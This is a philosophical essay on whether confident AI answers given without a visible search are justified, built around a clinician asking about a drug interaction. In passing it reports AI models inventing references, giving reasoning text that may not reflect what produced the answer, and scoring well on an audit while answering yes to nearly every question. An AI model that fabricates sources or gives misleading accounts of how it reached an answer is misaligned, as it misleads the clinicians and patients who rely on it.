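# Whether confident AI answers given without a visible search for evidence are epistemically justified

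## What does it mean to ask whether a confident AI answer is justified?

Justification is a central concept in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief. A belief is justified when its holder believes as they ought to from the point of view of truth. Philosophers developed the concept for people, who can usually say something about how they came to their beliefs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer medical, legal and technical questions confidently, often with no sign of where the answer came from. Whether such an answer is justified depends partly on what justification requires and partly on how these systems produce their answers.

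In a hypothetical case, a clinician wants to add a second type of drug to one her patient already takes. She asks an AI model whether the patient can safely take the two types together. The model immediately answers yes, with 97% confidence, and gives no source. A wrong answer could seriously harm the patient, and the clinician has a few minutes before she must write the prescription. The 97% is the model's stated confidence, a probability it generated as part of the written reply.

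### Three ways the answer could have arrived

The reply may have come straight from parametric knowledge. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for the information about the world that a model stores in its parameters, or weights, during training and that questions can later draw out. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how the model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. This procedure does not record which document a fact came from. Current models cannot in general trace a passage of their output back to the texts behind it, according to *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026), and the references they supply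 on request are frequently invented.

When a model answers without a visible search, an outsider can inspect the words of the answer and, where the vendor supplies them, the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Asking the model why it said yes is of limited help, because it will reply with reasons that would support the answer if true. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes such reasons from a trace of the internal activity that produced the answer.

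A second possibility is that the model wrote reasoning text first but searched for nothing. It might have written out how the body breaks down each drug, noticed a shared enzyme and weighed how much that matters. This can combine facts stored separately in the weights, but it adds no outside information about the drugs. How much of the reasoning the clinician could read depends on the vendor. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*, but a developer can opt in to a summary and see how many tokens the reasoning used. In the guide's example, reasoning used 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens, a count that indicates how long the model worked but not what it considered. Even fully open reasoning text may not be faithful, meaning that it may not accurately reflect what produced the answer.

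In another case, the model ran a search and the system logged it. OpenAI's *Web search* lists what such a log contains: usually the queries, along with the pages the model opened, its searches within a page, and the addresses the answer cites. The *Citations* page from xAI, which develops the Grok models, separates a list of every source the system came across from a list of the links placed in the answer. The clinician can now open the page and read the evidence, but she cannot tell from the log whether the page made any difference to the answer.

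A search does not always improve an answer, either. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a failure in which the model's weights held the correct value for an identifier, but the search returned a wrong value and the system used it to compute the final result.

### Justified, true and known

If the two drugs are in fact safe together, the answer is true, but it may still be unjustified, since a coin toss could have produced the same yes. A justified belief can also be false. A clinician who checks a current, carefully edited interaction reference and finds the pair listed as safe is justified in believing it, even if the drugs cause a reaction that nobody has yet documented. Later harm to the patient would not change whether the clinician's belief was justified when she wrote the prescription.

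Knowledge also requires truth, and most philosophers think that even a true and justified belief can fall short of knowledge. Suppose the printer swapped two entries in the clinician's reference, so that she reads the verdict on a different pair of drugs, and both pairs happen to be safe. She has good reason for her belief and it is true, but she is right by luck, and few would say that she knows. Clayton Littlejohn's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* (2025), reports no consensus that knowledge requires justification at all. Justification is the more useful notion for the clinician because she has to act before anyone can tell her whether the answer was true.

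A person can also have good grounds for a belief without holding it because of them. Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* gives the example of two jurors who have followed a murder trial closely and have ample evidence of guilt. Miss Knowit convicts on that evidence, while Miss Not convicts because the defendant looks suspicious. Both have propositional justification, meaning that they have good grounds for believing the defendant guilty, whether or not they use them. Only Miss Knowit's belief is justified as she actually holds it, which is called doxastic justification. The link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it is the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, it is generally thought necessary but not sufficient for justification.

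Turri uses two more jurors to show why basing a belief on good evidence is not sufficient to justify it. Both reason explicitly from the motive, the threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, but one of them thinks these prove guilt because of a tea-leaf reading. Her belief is based on good evidence but is still unjustified, because justification also depends on how she uses that evidence.

In the drug case, too, the model's weights may well hold sound pharmacology that supports a yes, but that doesn't show the answer came from it. The model may have said yes because questions in that form, about common drugs, mostly get a yes in its training text. Millière and Buckner warn that models can be right for the wrong reasons, succeeding on a benchmark through superficial regularities and then failing when someone makes a trivial change to the question. Turri's own proposal is that a person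 has justification for a belief because she has some way of arriving at it that would leave the belief well founded. If that is right, pharmacology in the weights that the model cannot competently apply to the question would not even count as grounds it has.

### Must the grounds be accessible?

Internalists hold that what justifies a belief must lie within the believer's own perspective. Some require that the believer be able to reach it by reflection, while others require only that it be part of the believer's mental life, whether or not reflection can reach it. Either way, two believers who are exactly alike on the inside are justified in believing the same things. Externalists deny this and hold that something outside the believer's perspective can make the difference, such as whether the method behind the belief tends to give true results.

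The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued for internalism in 1980 with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour judged the belief unjustified because Norman himself has no reason to hold it. Amia Srinivasan supports externalism with the case of Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist against Arabs. Nour cannot point to anything he did, but he is racist, and she had unconsciously registered subtle cues. Srinivasan thinks that Nour's belief is justified and counts as knowledge.

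A model that answers from its weights resembles Norman if we think of it as an oracle, and Nour if we think of it as sensitive to many real cues in what people have written. We cannot tell from the stories alone which picture is better. Hila (2025) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that models come close only to externalist justification, because they reliably pass on information that other people worked out the reasons for, but have no reflective grasp of those reasons. Many externalists take a position between the two camps, requiring both a reliable method and something on the believer's side, such as a properly exercised competence.

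For an internalist, justification depends on grounds the believer can access, whether or not a bystander can see them. A pharmacist who says "yes, fine" and walks on has shown no evidence, but she may be able to recite the trials if someone stops her. Conversely, a hospital's logs could preserve a search that the model cannot recall a week later. The lack of a visible search on the clinician's screen therefore does not settle whether the model is justified in the internalist's sense, though it bears heavily on whether the clinician is.

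### Whose justification?

Someone who asks whether the answer is justified could be asking about the model's state when it produced the answer, about the belief the clinician forms after reading it, or about the hospital's decision to let clinicians rely on the system.

The first of these can be addressed without settling whether models have beliefs, which philosophers dispute. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that models are epistemic agents who could deserve trust or fail to deserve it. Marchal and colleagues, following reliabilist views, allow that a system can yield justified outputs without understanding truth, so long as it reliably tracks it. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) assesses outputs as knowledge claims, by whether their force matches the evidence the system has, without ascribing a mind to the system.

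*On trusting chatbots* (Magnus 2025) addresses the clinician's question, which is how to decide whether to believe the output in front of her. She can draw on the output itself, her own knowledge of pharmacology, and whatever she knows of the system's record. The hospital is choosing a policy rather than forming a belief about one pair of drugs, so it has to weigh costs, alternatives and how often the model will be used. If its clinicians ask 50,000 questions a year and the model really is right 97% of the time, they will get 1,500 wrong answers.

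The three verdicts can differ. Suppose training gave the model an accurate representation of how both drug types act, its yes depends on that representation, and it almost always gets such questions right. An externalist can then call the model's state justified. But if the clinician is using the program for the first time, she doesn't know whether its 97% is reliable, and anyone who thinks she needs some reason to trust a source will find her belief poorly supported.

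In a second version of the case, the model says yes to almost every pair, and the hospital has audited 2,000 of its answers and found 98% of them right. The clinician has read only that figure, which gives her a respectable reason to believe the answer. But the model's yes has nothing to do with the two drugs she asked about. It scored 98% because clinicians mostly ask about safe pairs. Of the 2,000 pairs audited, 1,960 were safe, and the model also said yes to all 40 dangerous ones. If the hospital broke its audit down into safe and dangerous pairs, it would see this and could not defend relying on the system. If the clinician learned this, she would acquire a defeater, information that removes the justification she had.

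A hospital may also reasonably use a system whose answers alone would not justify its clinicians, or anyone else, in believing them, provided a pharmacist independently checks every yes before the drugs leave the dispensary. Hila argues that people who settle for reliably correct results without understanding them weaken the justification of their own beliefs, and that when enough people do so, the shared standards for giving and checking reasons weaken too. This harm does not show up in any single answer, and Hila accordingly proposes norms for institutions and legislatures as well as for individual users.

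### What "no visible search" can mean

That the clinician saw no search is a fact about her screen, and at least three different histories could lie behind it.

The model may not have searched at all, even in a product built for searching. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 13,929 answers that 11 models gave in search mode in March and April 2025. In 15.6% of them, the logs recorded no visit to any website; for Google's Gemini models the share was 34%. An answer given without a search depends entirely on the model's weights, so it matters whether they could contain the fact. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models, all of them now dated, on multiple-choice questions. Without search, the models got about 99% right on widely known facts. On news from two days in November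 2025, probably after their training had ended, they got between 19% and 39%, with abstentions counted as wrong. Newer models have the same gap when the questions are hard. On *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of complex questions built on fresh facts, the best model without tools, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 9.0% in English. The missing search may therefore matter little to the clinician if textbooks have covered her two drugs for decades, but if a regulator issued a warning last month, the answer very likely doesn't take it into account.

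The search may also have happened long ago and been done by other people. Researchers ran the trials, editors compiled the interaction tables, and the text ended up in the training data. Strictly, the model did not search for evidence, since it took no step towards this question before settling it. But a pharmacist who learned the tables ten years ago and answers from memory is in a similar position, and nobody would call her answer groundless. The problem is that the clinician cannot find out which trials support the model's yes, or whether anyone has since withdrawn them.

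The remaining possibility is that the AI searched without showing her. Strauss and colleagues found that 92% of Gemini's answers carried no clickable citation, although the median Gemini answer drew on four websites. OpenAI's GPT-4o models seemed to disclose almost everything, but 7% of their citations pointed to pages missing from their own logs. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trims the logs, but they grant that the models may have cited some pages from memory. Developers also have to request the list of sources behind an OpenAI search, so an application can run a search and display none of it. Researchers can also misjudge whether a model searched. Pathirage and Srijomkwan discovered that their method of detecting Gemini searches was defective, and they could not verify the method they used for Claude.

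When a model searches for evidence but doesn't show the search, this affects whether the model's answer is justified more than whether the clinician is justified in believing it. The answer may have had current, relevant support, but she can't see that support, so she has no more reason to believe the answer. She would benefit from the model disclosing its search, not from it searching more. Strauss and colleagues urge developers and corporate buyers to insist on a standard record of every retrieval step, which would at least let a hospital check whether the model had searched at all.

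## Must a justified believer have looked for more evidence?

The clinician's model answered without consulting anything. Philosophers disagreed about whether this kind of omission matters long before language models existed. Some think a justified believer must have looked into the matter properly, so they would count the omission against the answer however much pharmacology the model had learned. Others think only the evidence a believer already has can affect whether a belief is justified.

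### What the shipowner did wrong

Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that it is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs, and he wonders whether to pay for an overhaul. He talks himself out of the worry by telling himself that the ship has always come home before and that Providence will surely protect the families on board. He watches it leave with sincere confidence, and when it sinks he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because the wrong lay in "how he got" the belief, not in what he believed.

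With that phrase, Clifford faults the owner for stifling his doubts and avoiding an inspection. He also complains that the owner had no right to believe on the evidence before him. This second complaint doesn't depend on a duty to investigate, because evidence that a ship is old and much repaired doesn't support confidence in it. Both complaints apply to the owner, so we cannot tell from his case which one makes the belief unjustified.

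Suppose that a different owner from Clifford's bought his ship last month with a clean survey from a reputable yard and has heard nothing to suggest she is unsound. A second inspection would take an afternoon and would reveal rot that the surveyor missed, but he doesn't order one. His belief that she is sound fits all the evidence he has, even though he hasn't looked for more. A model that has learned a lot of sound pharmacology and answers without running a search is more like this owner than like Clifford's.

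Clifford anticipates the objection that only the shipowner's action deserves blame, since a man can be certain his ship is sound and still have her examined. He agrees that the owner should have her examined, but thinks that a man already convinced cannot investigate fairly, so we cannot condemn the action and excuse the belief. He says that a man too busy to study a question should have no time to believe either, though such a man may still act. Clifford thinks we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence is too weak to justify belief, because acting and watching the results gives us better evidence. The clinician could therefore prescribe without believing that the drugs are safe together, though it is uncomfortable to justify treating a patient by the evidence the results will provide.

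### The evidentialist answer

Feldman and Conee's *Evidentialism* (1985) gives the standard statement of the opposing view. An attitude towards a proposition (belief, disbelief or suspended judgement) is justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. Someone who looks at a green lawn in daylight is justified in believing that there is something green in front of them. Nobody is justified in believing that the number of ducks in the world is even, because our evidence makes an odd number equally likely, so we should suspend judgement. The condition does not mention how the person got the evidence or what else they might have found.

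Under evidentialism, a student who is too lazy to visit the library can be fully justified in a belief about the causes of a famine, but only if the one textbook chapter he has read clearly supports it and he has no sign that the chapter is unrepresentative. If the chapter mentions that historians disagree, the belief may no longer fit his evidence. If he stays away from the library because he suspects that the books would refute him, that suspicion is itself evidence against his view.

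Feldman's own example, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is of a professor going to see a film. Yesterday's newspaper gave the time as 8:00, and films usually show at the same time each day, so he believes it starts at 8:00 today. He is holding today's paper but doesn't check it. The film starts at 7:30, as today's paper says. His wife tells him that he wasn't justified in believing this. Feldman thinks he was, because as he drove to the cinema he believed exactly what his evidence supported. Feldman treats whether he should have collected more evidence as a separate question.

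Evidentialists usually add that this separate question isn't epistemic. Thomas Kelly argued in 2003 that our reasons for gathering evidence are instrumental, because they depend on what we want to find out or achieve. Once we have the evidence, what it is rational to believe no longer depends on our goals. Feldman likewise classed questions about gathering more evidence as moral or prudential. On this view the professor was imprudent, and a doctor who behaved like him would be negligent, but neither would hold an unjustified belief. In 1985 Feldman and Conee granted that responsible evidence-gathering has some epistemic significance, since a thorough pursuit of the truth may require it. But they pointed out that hardly anyone pursues the truth that thoroughly, and everyone has some justified beliefs.

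### Arguments for a duty to look

Hilary Kornblith made an early case against this division in 1983, which Simion sets out in *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts*. Jones, a headstrong young physicist, presents a paper and expects praise. A senior colleague raises a devastating objection, but Jones pays so little attention that he doesn't hear it and goes on believing his theory. Kornblith thinks that when we ask whether a belief is justified, we are asking whether it came from the kind of action that an epistemically responsible person might have taken. Such a person wants true beliefs and acts accordingly, so he would have listened. Jones still believes his theory partly because he didn't listen, so his belief is unjustified.

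Feldman and Conee reply that the story doesn't say whether Jones noticed the objection, which is crucial. If he noticed that a senior colleague was objecting, that fact is evidence against his theory, and evidentialists can agree that his belief may have lost its justification. If he was too busy admiring his own paper to notice, his evidence is the same as before the talk, and his belief is as justified as it was then. He may be an unpleasant man who lacks intellectual integrity, but these flaws in his character don't affect whether his belief is justified.

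The second half of this reply is harder to accept, since only vanity kept Jones from hearing the objection. Yet anyone who rejects it must say that a remark that had no effect on his mind changed what he was justified in believing. Simion accepts this consequence and counts the colleague's testimony as a defeater. But she disagrees with Kornblith's explanation, which rests on responsibility and on a desire for truth that everyone ought to have because true beliefs help us get whatever else we want. She objects that some of the things we want are bad for us, and that a norm that exists only to serve such desires has little force.

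Richard Hall and Charles Johnson argued in 1998 that if we have a basic duty to believe truths, we ought to seek more evidence whenever our evidence leaves us less than certain, because more evidence would help us fulfil that duty. Feldman and Conee had already examined a similar duty proposed by Roderick Chisholm, that we must try our best to believe all and only the truths among the propositions we consider. They argued that if trying our best means doing whatever in fact leads us to the truth, then a reckless guess that happens to be right would be justified. If it means following our evidence, the duty is nearly the same as evidentialism. Their reply doesn't cover looking for more evidence, which is another way of trying. But Hall and Johnson's argument makes it hard to say when we may stop looking, because we are certain of almost nothing.

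Sanford Goldberg's argument is limited by what other people are entitled to expect of us. In a case adapted from Holly Smith, a paediatrician still believes in a treatment that recent research has discredited. The journals reporting the research are on display in his office, unopened. His patients' parents are entitled to assume that he reads them, so he should have known. An evidentialist can say that he failed in his professional and moral duties but believed what his evidence supported. She might add that a doctor who sees a shelf of unread journals every day has some evidence that his knowledge is out of date. As Simion points out in *Resistance to Evidence*, relying on expectations also means that bad social norms would help determine who is justified. If a town expected its doctors to consult an astrologer, a doctor who refused would lack evidence that he "should" have had.

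Nathan Ballantyne's work on unpossessed evidence is closer to evidentialism. Consider someone who has read two of the forty books on a disputed question and knows that the other thirty-eight exist, but not what is in them. Unless she has reason to think that her two are a fair sample, the existence of the others should make her less confident. Evidentialists can accept this, because her knowledge that the other books exist is part of her evidence. That knowledge doesn't oblige her to read them, since she could lower her confidence instead. The clinician's model also had this option, since it could have answered yes with less than 97% confidence.

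Carolina Flores and Elise Woodard argue that the duty to look for evidence is epistemic, based on how we criticise people. If we legitimately criticise people epistemically for something they do, they argue, we have reason to think that epistemic norms govern it. The criticism is epistemic because we trust the person less as a source of information. In their example, Gabe reports that there are 10% fewer jobs in finance this year than last. He took the figure from an old magazine in his therapist's waiting room and assumed that it was current. When we find this out, we rely on him less, even if the figure is right and he had no professional or moral duty to check it. Moral criticism need not reduce our trust in this way. A gossip who pries into other people's lives may deserve moral blame for gathering evidence, but we would still trust what she tells us about the neighbours.

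An evidentialist might answer that Gabe ignored evidence he already had, since everyone knows that waiting-room magazines are old. Flores and Woodard reply that we would also criticise people who had no such clue, such as someone who has spent years getting all her news from a few like-minded sources and has no idea what she is missing. They also deny that gathering evidence differs in kind from responding to it. Drawing the right conclusion from a large body of evidence can take more effort than typing a question into a search engine, and we are often wrong about what is in our own minds.

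Flores and Woodard's argument makes it hard to treat every failure to look for evidence as merely practical, but it doesn't show that a justified believer must have looked. They allow that Gabe may be justified on the evidence he has, and offer their norm as an addition to the evidentialist one. *Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* (2023), a dissertation from the University of Rochester, defends the same distinction from the evidentialist side, arguing that a belief can be justified even though the believer was epistemically irresponsible in not finding out more. If this distinction is right, Kornblith was right that Jones did something epistemically wrong, but went too far in concluding that his belief was unjustified.

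### When evidence is available

Many philosophers have looked for a compromise in which beliefs are justified by the evidence available to the believer, whether or not she has collected it. This gives the expected verdict on the paediatrician, but "available" is hard to define. Michael Zimmerman describes available evidence as evidence that someone in some sense can, and in some sense ought to, make use of, and admits that he cannot say exactly what "can" and "ought" mean here.

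The physical presence of evidence is clearly not enough to make someone who missed it unjustified. Until the 1970s, biologists had no clear evidence that some ecosystems run on chemical energy instead of sunlight. The evidence was at vents on the ocean floor, and someone had to build a submersible that could reach them. It would be odd to call earlier biologists unjustified for not having it. Radio astronomers had long been hearing a faint background noise, but they could not recognise it as evidence for the Big Bang until physicists realised in the 1960s that the theory predicted it.

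A believer may also have good reason not to collect more evidence. An archaeologist looking for a Roman camp in northern Greece may have historical sources and satellite images that point to one area. An aerial laser survey would give her better evidence, but the money could pay for several other projects. If she decides that the evidence she has is good enough, she does not seem to lose her justification. Every inquiry uses time and money that other inquiries need, so we cannot condemn people merely for not collecting available evidence. On one proposal, justification depends on how sensibly a believer divides limited resources among all the questions she is pursuing.

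The archaeologist is excused because getting more evidence would take too many resources, but that excuse can hardly cover an AI model that skips a single lookup with its search tool. If a lookup takes a second, almost everything on the public internet is available in the sense that the model can get it. This doesn't settle when the model should stop searching, however. An answer might contain forty factual claims that each take a second to check, and each page the model opens might refer to ten more, so a model that checked everything easy to check would never finish.

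The Rochester dissertation offers a more useful test. It holds that a person has a duty to acquire evidence only if her existing evidence gives her an interest in the question, and she has good reason to think that she can understand the new evidence, that she can easily get it, and that it has a significant chance of changing her mind. With a search tool, evidence is almost always easy to get, so the duty depends almost entirely on the chance of a changed mind. That chance is too low for a lookup on the capital of France, and may be too low for one on a long-established pair of drugs, but it is high enough for one on a newly marketed drug. There is a separate dispute about how far the possibility of serious harm raises the requirement.

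A model also can't simply add a search result to its evidence. In July 2020 Florida's health department reported that more than 30% of recent Covid tests on people under 18 were positive, about twice the adult rate. The department withdrew the report because a coding error had left out many negative results, and the next week's figure was 13.4%. A reader who trusted the first number would have abandoned a well-supported belief that the virus spread less easily among the young. Critics of evidentialism conclude that we often need to inquire further to learn how good our evidence is. Feldman and Conee could answer that the reader's evidence included everything she already knew about the virus, which made an error in the report quite likely. On either view, looking up one more source can leave a careless believer worse off.

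### Inquiring well and believing well

Jane Friedman sees a deeper problem than a missing duty. She argues that the norms of inquiry, which she calls "zetetic", from the Greek for seeking, conflict with the usual norms of belief. Suppose you stand outside the Chrysler Building for an hour counting its windows. Meanwhile, you receive excellent evidence about the traffic, the weather and the people walking past. The usual norms permit you to form beliefs on any of it, but doing so would make you lose count, so the norms of your inquiry require you to ignore it. Friedman concludes that epistemic and zetetic norms belong to a single domain, and that philosophers may have to revise the usual norms of belief.

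Evidentialists can reply, as Feldman and Conee do, that their principle doesn't require anyone to believe anything and only states when an attitude would be justified. The window-counter can therefore ignore the passers-by without violating it. But later in the same paper, Feldman and Conee say that a person epistemically ought to have the attitudes that fit her evidence, and that kind of "ought" does weigh against what the window-counter is doing.

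Believing and inquiring can also conflict over a single question. Friedman holds that genuinely inquiring into a question requires suspending judgement about it. If your present evidence supports answering yes, evidentialists think you are justified in believing that answer, but on Friedman's view you cannot believe it and still be inquiring. Clifford had a similar worry about the convinced shipowner. Friedman's requirement may be too strict, since people do seem to double-check things they believe, such as that they locked the door. Still, there is a real risk that a model will settle on an answer early and then have no reason to call its search tool.

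In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, David Thorstad argues that epistemic norms govern only belief, and that we should judge inquiry by everything that matters about it, including the time and resources it takes and the value of the knowledge it produces. In the discussion following Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to the book, Alexandra Peláez objects that an inquiry can be a waste of time and still go well or badly as an inquiry. Someone who unwisely decides to investigate a conspiracy theory, for example, may still weigh the counterevidence carefully. Thorstad replies that he can accept this, because an activity can have standards of its own that aren't epistemic, as chess does. His approach has the advantage of letting a company weigh delay, expense and accuracy together when it decides how often its model should search.

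### A model that could have searched and one that could not

Suppose two products use the same model, and both answer the clinician's question yes with 97% confidence. One gives the model a search tool, which the model doesn't use. The other has no search tool.

To apply evidentialism, we first have to decide what evidence a model has. The obvious candidate is the text of the question. Conee and Feldman also count internal states other than beliefs as part of a person's evidence, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Evidentialism* explains. An evidentialist who thinks a model can have evidence could therefore include some of the internal activity that the question triggers. Either way, the two models have almost the same evidence, so their answers are about equally justified. The one difference is that developers normally describe a tool in the model's input, so the first model has information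 that it can retrieve newer material with one call, but not about what that material contains.

Ballantyne's point applies to both models. Each has a training cut-off, and each has learned from its training text that regulators keep issuing drug warnings. If nothing in the weights makes a recent warning about this pair of drugs unlikely, neither model's evidence supports 97% confidence. The second model has a complete excuse for not searching but none for being so confident. Like Clifford's busy man, it could have held back, for instance by saying that it knew of no interaction up to a certain date and that the clinician should check for anything newer. But Simion argues that suspending judgement needs justification just as belief does, so a model that refused to commit itself on a thoroughly studied pair would also be making a mistake.

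Philosophers who accept a duty to gather evidence will treat the two models differently. If one of the drugs is new, the first model failed to get evidence that was easy to reach and quite likely to change its answer, while the second could not have got it. On Goldberg's approach, a clinician using a product sold as checking current sources is also entitled to expect a check, but she could not expect one from a product that plainly told her it had no access to any. Kornblith's account is harder to apply because it depends on what an agent who wanted true beliefs would have done, and it is far from clear that a model wants anything. The product's builders have aims and could have set it up differently, so his kind of criticism fits them better.

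### Can a trained search policy breach a norm?

A model's search policy is its learned tendency to call the search tool for some questions and not for others. Nobody decides afresh each time whether to search, but this needn't exempt the policy from norms, since evidentialists themselves deny that epistemic assessment requires choice. Feldman and Conee describe a paranoid man who cannot help believing that someone is spying on him. His belief is unjustified even though he doesn't deserve blame for it.

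Matthew Chrisman's distinction between what someone ought to do and how something ought to be extends the point to dispositions. He observes that a clock's chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, although the clock cannot decide to follow a rule. In the same sense, a search policy ought to produce a lookup when the weights are likely to be out of date and the answer matters, and a policy that regularly fails to do so is defective. Simion complains that norms of this kind can be very thin, since people also say that beds ought to be made by eight in the morning. On her own, more demanding account, resisting easily available evidence is a malfunction, like that of a biological trait that fails to take in what it needs to do its job.

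When we apply the malfunction account to a model, the result depends on what the model's policy is supposed to do. If developers rewarded the model for correct answers and penalized it for every search, then training selected for skipping searches that rarely improve the answer. By that measure the policy works well, even if it gives the clinician an outdated answer. We can call it defective only by appealing to what she and the hospital need it to do, which developers may never have trained it for.

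The reduction in trust that Flores and Woodard rely on would be a poor guide to whether an AI has violated a norm of inquiry, because we also stop trusting a broken thermometer without supposing that it has violated one. Flores and Woodard accept that losing trust in someone counts as criticism only when we also judge them blameworthy or think they have damaged a relationship with us. The engineers who set the reward, and the hospital that bought the product without asking when it searches, are open to criticism in this sense.

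A single answer given without a search is also weak evidence that the model has a bad policy for deciding when to search. Feldman's professor followed a habit that works on most evenings, and a model that usually searches at the right times will sometimes skip a lookup that would have corrected it. A hospital could test the policy directly by asking the model about drug interactions for which regulators revised their guidance after its training ended, along with others for which the guidance has been stable for decades, and counting how often it searches in each group.

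## Do higher stakes raise the evidence a belief needs?

A wrong yes from the model could seriously harm the clinician's patient. If she had asked the same question at a pub quiz, a wrong answer would only have lost her a point. The model would have had the same evidence either way, so evidentialists think its answer would have been equally well justified. In their view, the stakes affect only what she may do with the answer. But since about 2000, several philosophers have argued that a belief needs more evidence to be justified when more depends on it.

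### The bank cases

The debate usually starts from a pair of stories that Keith DeRose devised and Jason Stanley adapted. In the version Schmidt (2023) uses in *Reasons, attenuators, and virtue*, Hannah and her wife Sarah are driving home on a Friday and plan to deposit their wages, but the bank has long queues. Hannah remembers that it was open on a Saturday morning a few weeks ago, so she says they can come back tomorrow. The bank will in fact be open. In the low-stakes story, they have no bills to pay. In the high-stakes story, their account is nearly empty, a mortgage payment is due on Sunday, and they are close to losing their home.

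Many philosophers judge that Hannah's belief that the bank will be open is justified, and counts as knowledge, only when the stakes are low, even though she relies on the same memory in both stories. If they are right, whether a belief is justified can depend on a practical factor that has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Philosophers call this view pragmatic encroachment and its denial purism. Evidentialists are purists, and so are most reliabilists, since Hannah's memory is equally reliable whatever the stakes.

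DeRose himself, like other contextualists, infers from his cases that the word "know" requires more evidence when the speaker has more at stake. In another of these cases, which Kim (2017) summarises in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, Thelma, Louise and Lena stop at their office, see their colleague John's hat on his door and hear someone mention him as if he were in. Thelma then collects on a small bet that John was at work, and says that Lena knows it too. Police investigating a crime ask Louise whether Lena knows that John was there, and Louise says no. Both women seem to be telling the truth about Lena. The contextualist view doesn't imply that Lena's belief is any better supported in one conversation than in the other.

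### From knowledge to action

Stanley and John Hawthorne have an argument for encroachment that relies less on how we talk about banks. As Gao explains in *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment*, it begins with the rule that your evidence for a claim is good enough for you to rely on that claim in deciding what to do if and only if you know it. We often defend and criticise actions by appealing to knowledge. A woman who took a certain street to a restaurant can say that she knew it was the shortest route, and the family of a man who skips health insurance can object that he doesn't know he will stay healthy.

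The next premise is that Hannah may rely on the bank being open tomorrow when little depends on it, but not when she could lose her home. Together with the rule about action, this implies that she knows in the low-stakes story but not in the high-stakes one. The last premise is that the stories differ only in practical factors. So practical factors help determine whether she knows.

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath reach the same conclusion by arguing that three attractive claims can't all be true. The first is purism. The second is fallibilism, the claim that you can know something despite a small chance that you are wrong. The third is that if you know something, your evidence is good enough for you to act on it. Suppose that someone knows something despite a 3% chance of error. We can make the consequences of error worse until it would be foolish for her to act on that belief. By the third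 claim, she then no longer knows it. Only the stakes have changed, so purism is false. Fantl and McGrath think purism is the weakest of the three claims. If we gave up fallibilism instead, we would have to deny that we know almost everything we take ourselves to know, since almost all of it has some chance of being wrong.

Fantl and McGrath extend the argument to justification with the principle that if you are justified in believing something, it is well enough supported to justify you in acting on it, whatever the action. In their example, Jeremy is going on holiday and asks a stranger whether the train stops at small places such as Foxboro. The stranger says it does, because someone told him so when he bought his ticket, and Jeremy reasonably believes him. Matt overhears this, but he urgently needs to be in Foxboro, so he ought to ask someone else before he boards. On their principle,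 Matt would not be justified in believing what Jeremy justifiably believes.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that knowing something is enough to entitle you to act on it. Jessica Brown describes a surgeon who has studied a patient's chart and knows that the left kidney must be removed. It still seems reasonable for her to check the chart again before she operates. If she knows and should check anyway, the need to check doesn't show that someone lacks knowledge. A defender of the claim could say that surgeons check routinely to guard against slips, but this is hard to reconcile with how natural it is to say that she knew all along.

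Timothy Williamson keeps the link between knowledge and action but says that Matt may well know that the train stops at Foxboro without knowing that he knows it. When a mistake would be serious, we judge this lack of second-order knowledge more harshly, which would explain why it seems wrong for Matt to board.

Encroachment also has some odd consequences. Nolfi, in *Another Kind of Pragmatic Encroachment*, points out that a belief could gain or lose its justification while the evidence for it stayed the same. If Hannah's lender called to extend her deadline, she would come to know that the bank opens on Saturdays without learning anything about the bank. DeRose and Baron Reed add that one person can be in two practical situations at once. A clinician filling in a quiz between patients would know that two drugs are safe together for the purposes of the quiz, but at the same moment not know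 it for the purposes of treating patients.

### How much confidence does the clinician need?

The connection between stakes and action can be made exact. Let p be the probability that the two drugs are safe together, G the gain if the clinician prescribes the second one and they are safe, and L the loss if she prescribes it and they are not. If she doesn't prescribe it, she gains and loses nothing. The expected value of prescribing is pG − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if

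p > L / (G + L).

Suppose for now the model's 97% is the correct probability, and measure gains and losses in units of the second drug's benefit, so G = 1. If the worst an interaction could cause is a nasty rash, L might be 4. The threshold is then 4/5, or 0.80, and the expected value of prescribing is 0.97 − 0.12 = 0.85. If an interaction could cause dangerous bleeding, L might be 99, which raises the threshold to 0.99 and lowers the expected value to 0.97 − 2.97 = −2. She should therefore prescribe on the basis of the model's answer when the risk is a rash, but not when it is dangerous bleeding.

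Now suppose that she can ring a pharmacist who is never wrong. There is a 97% chance that he will confirm that the drugs are safe, in which case she prescribes and gains 1. Otherwise she doesn't prescribe and loses nothing. Her expected value with the call is therefore 0.97, whatever the size of L. When the risk is a rash, her expected value without the call is 0.85, so the call adds 0.12. When the risk is a bleed, she wouldn't prescribe without the call and would gain nothing, so the call adds the full 0.97. If the delay lowers her expected value by 0.3, she should call only when the risk is a bleed.

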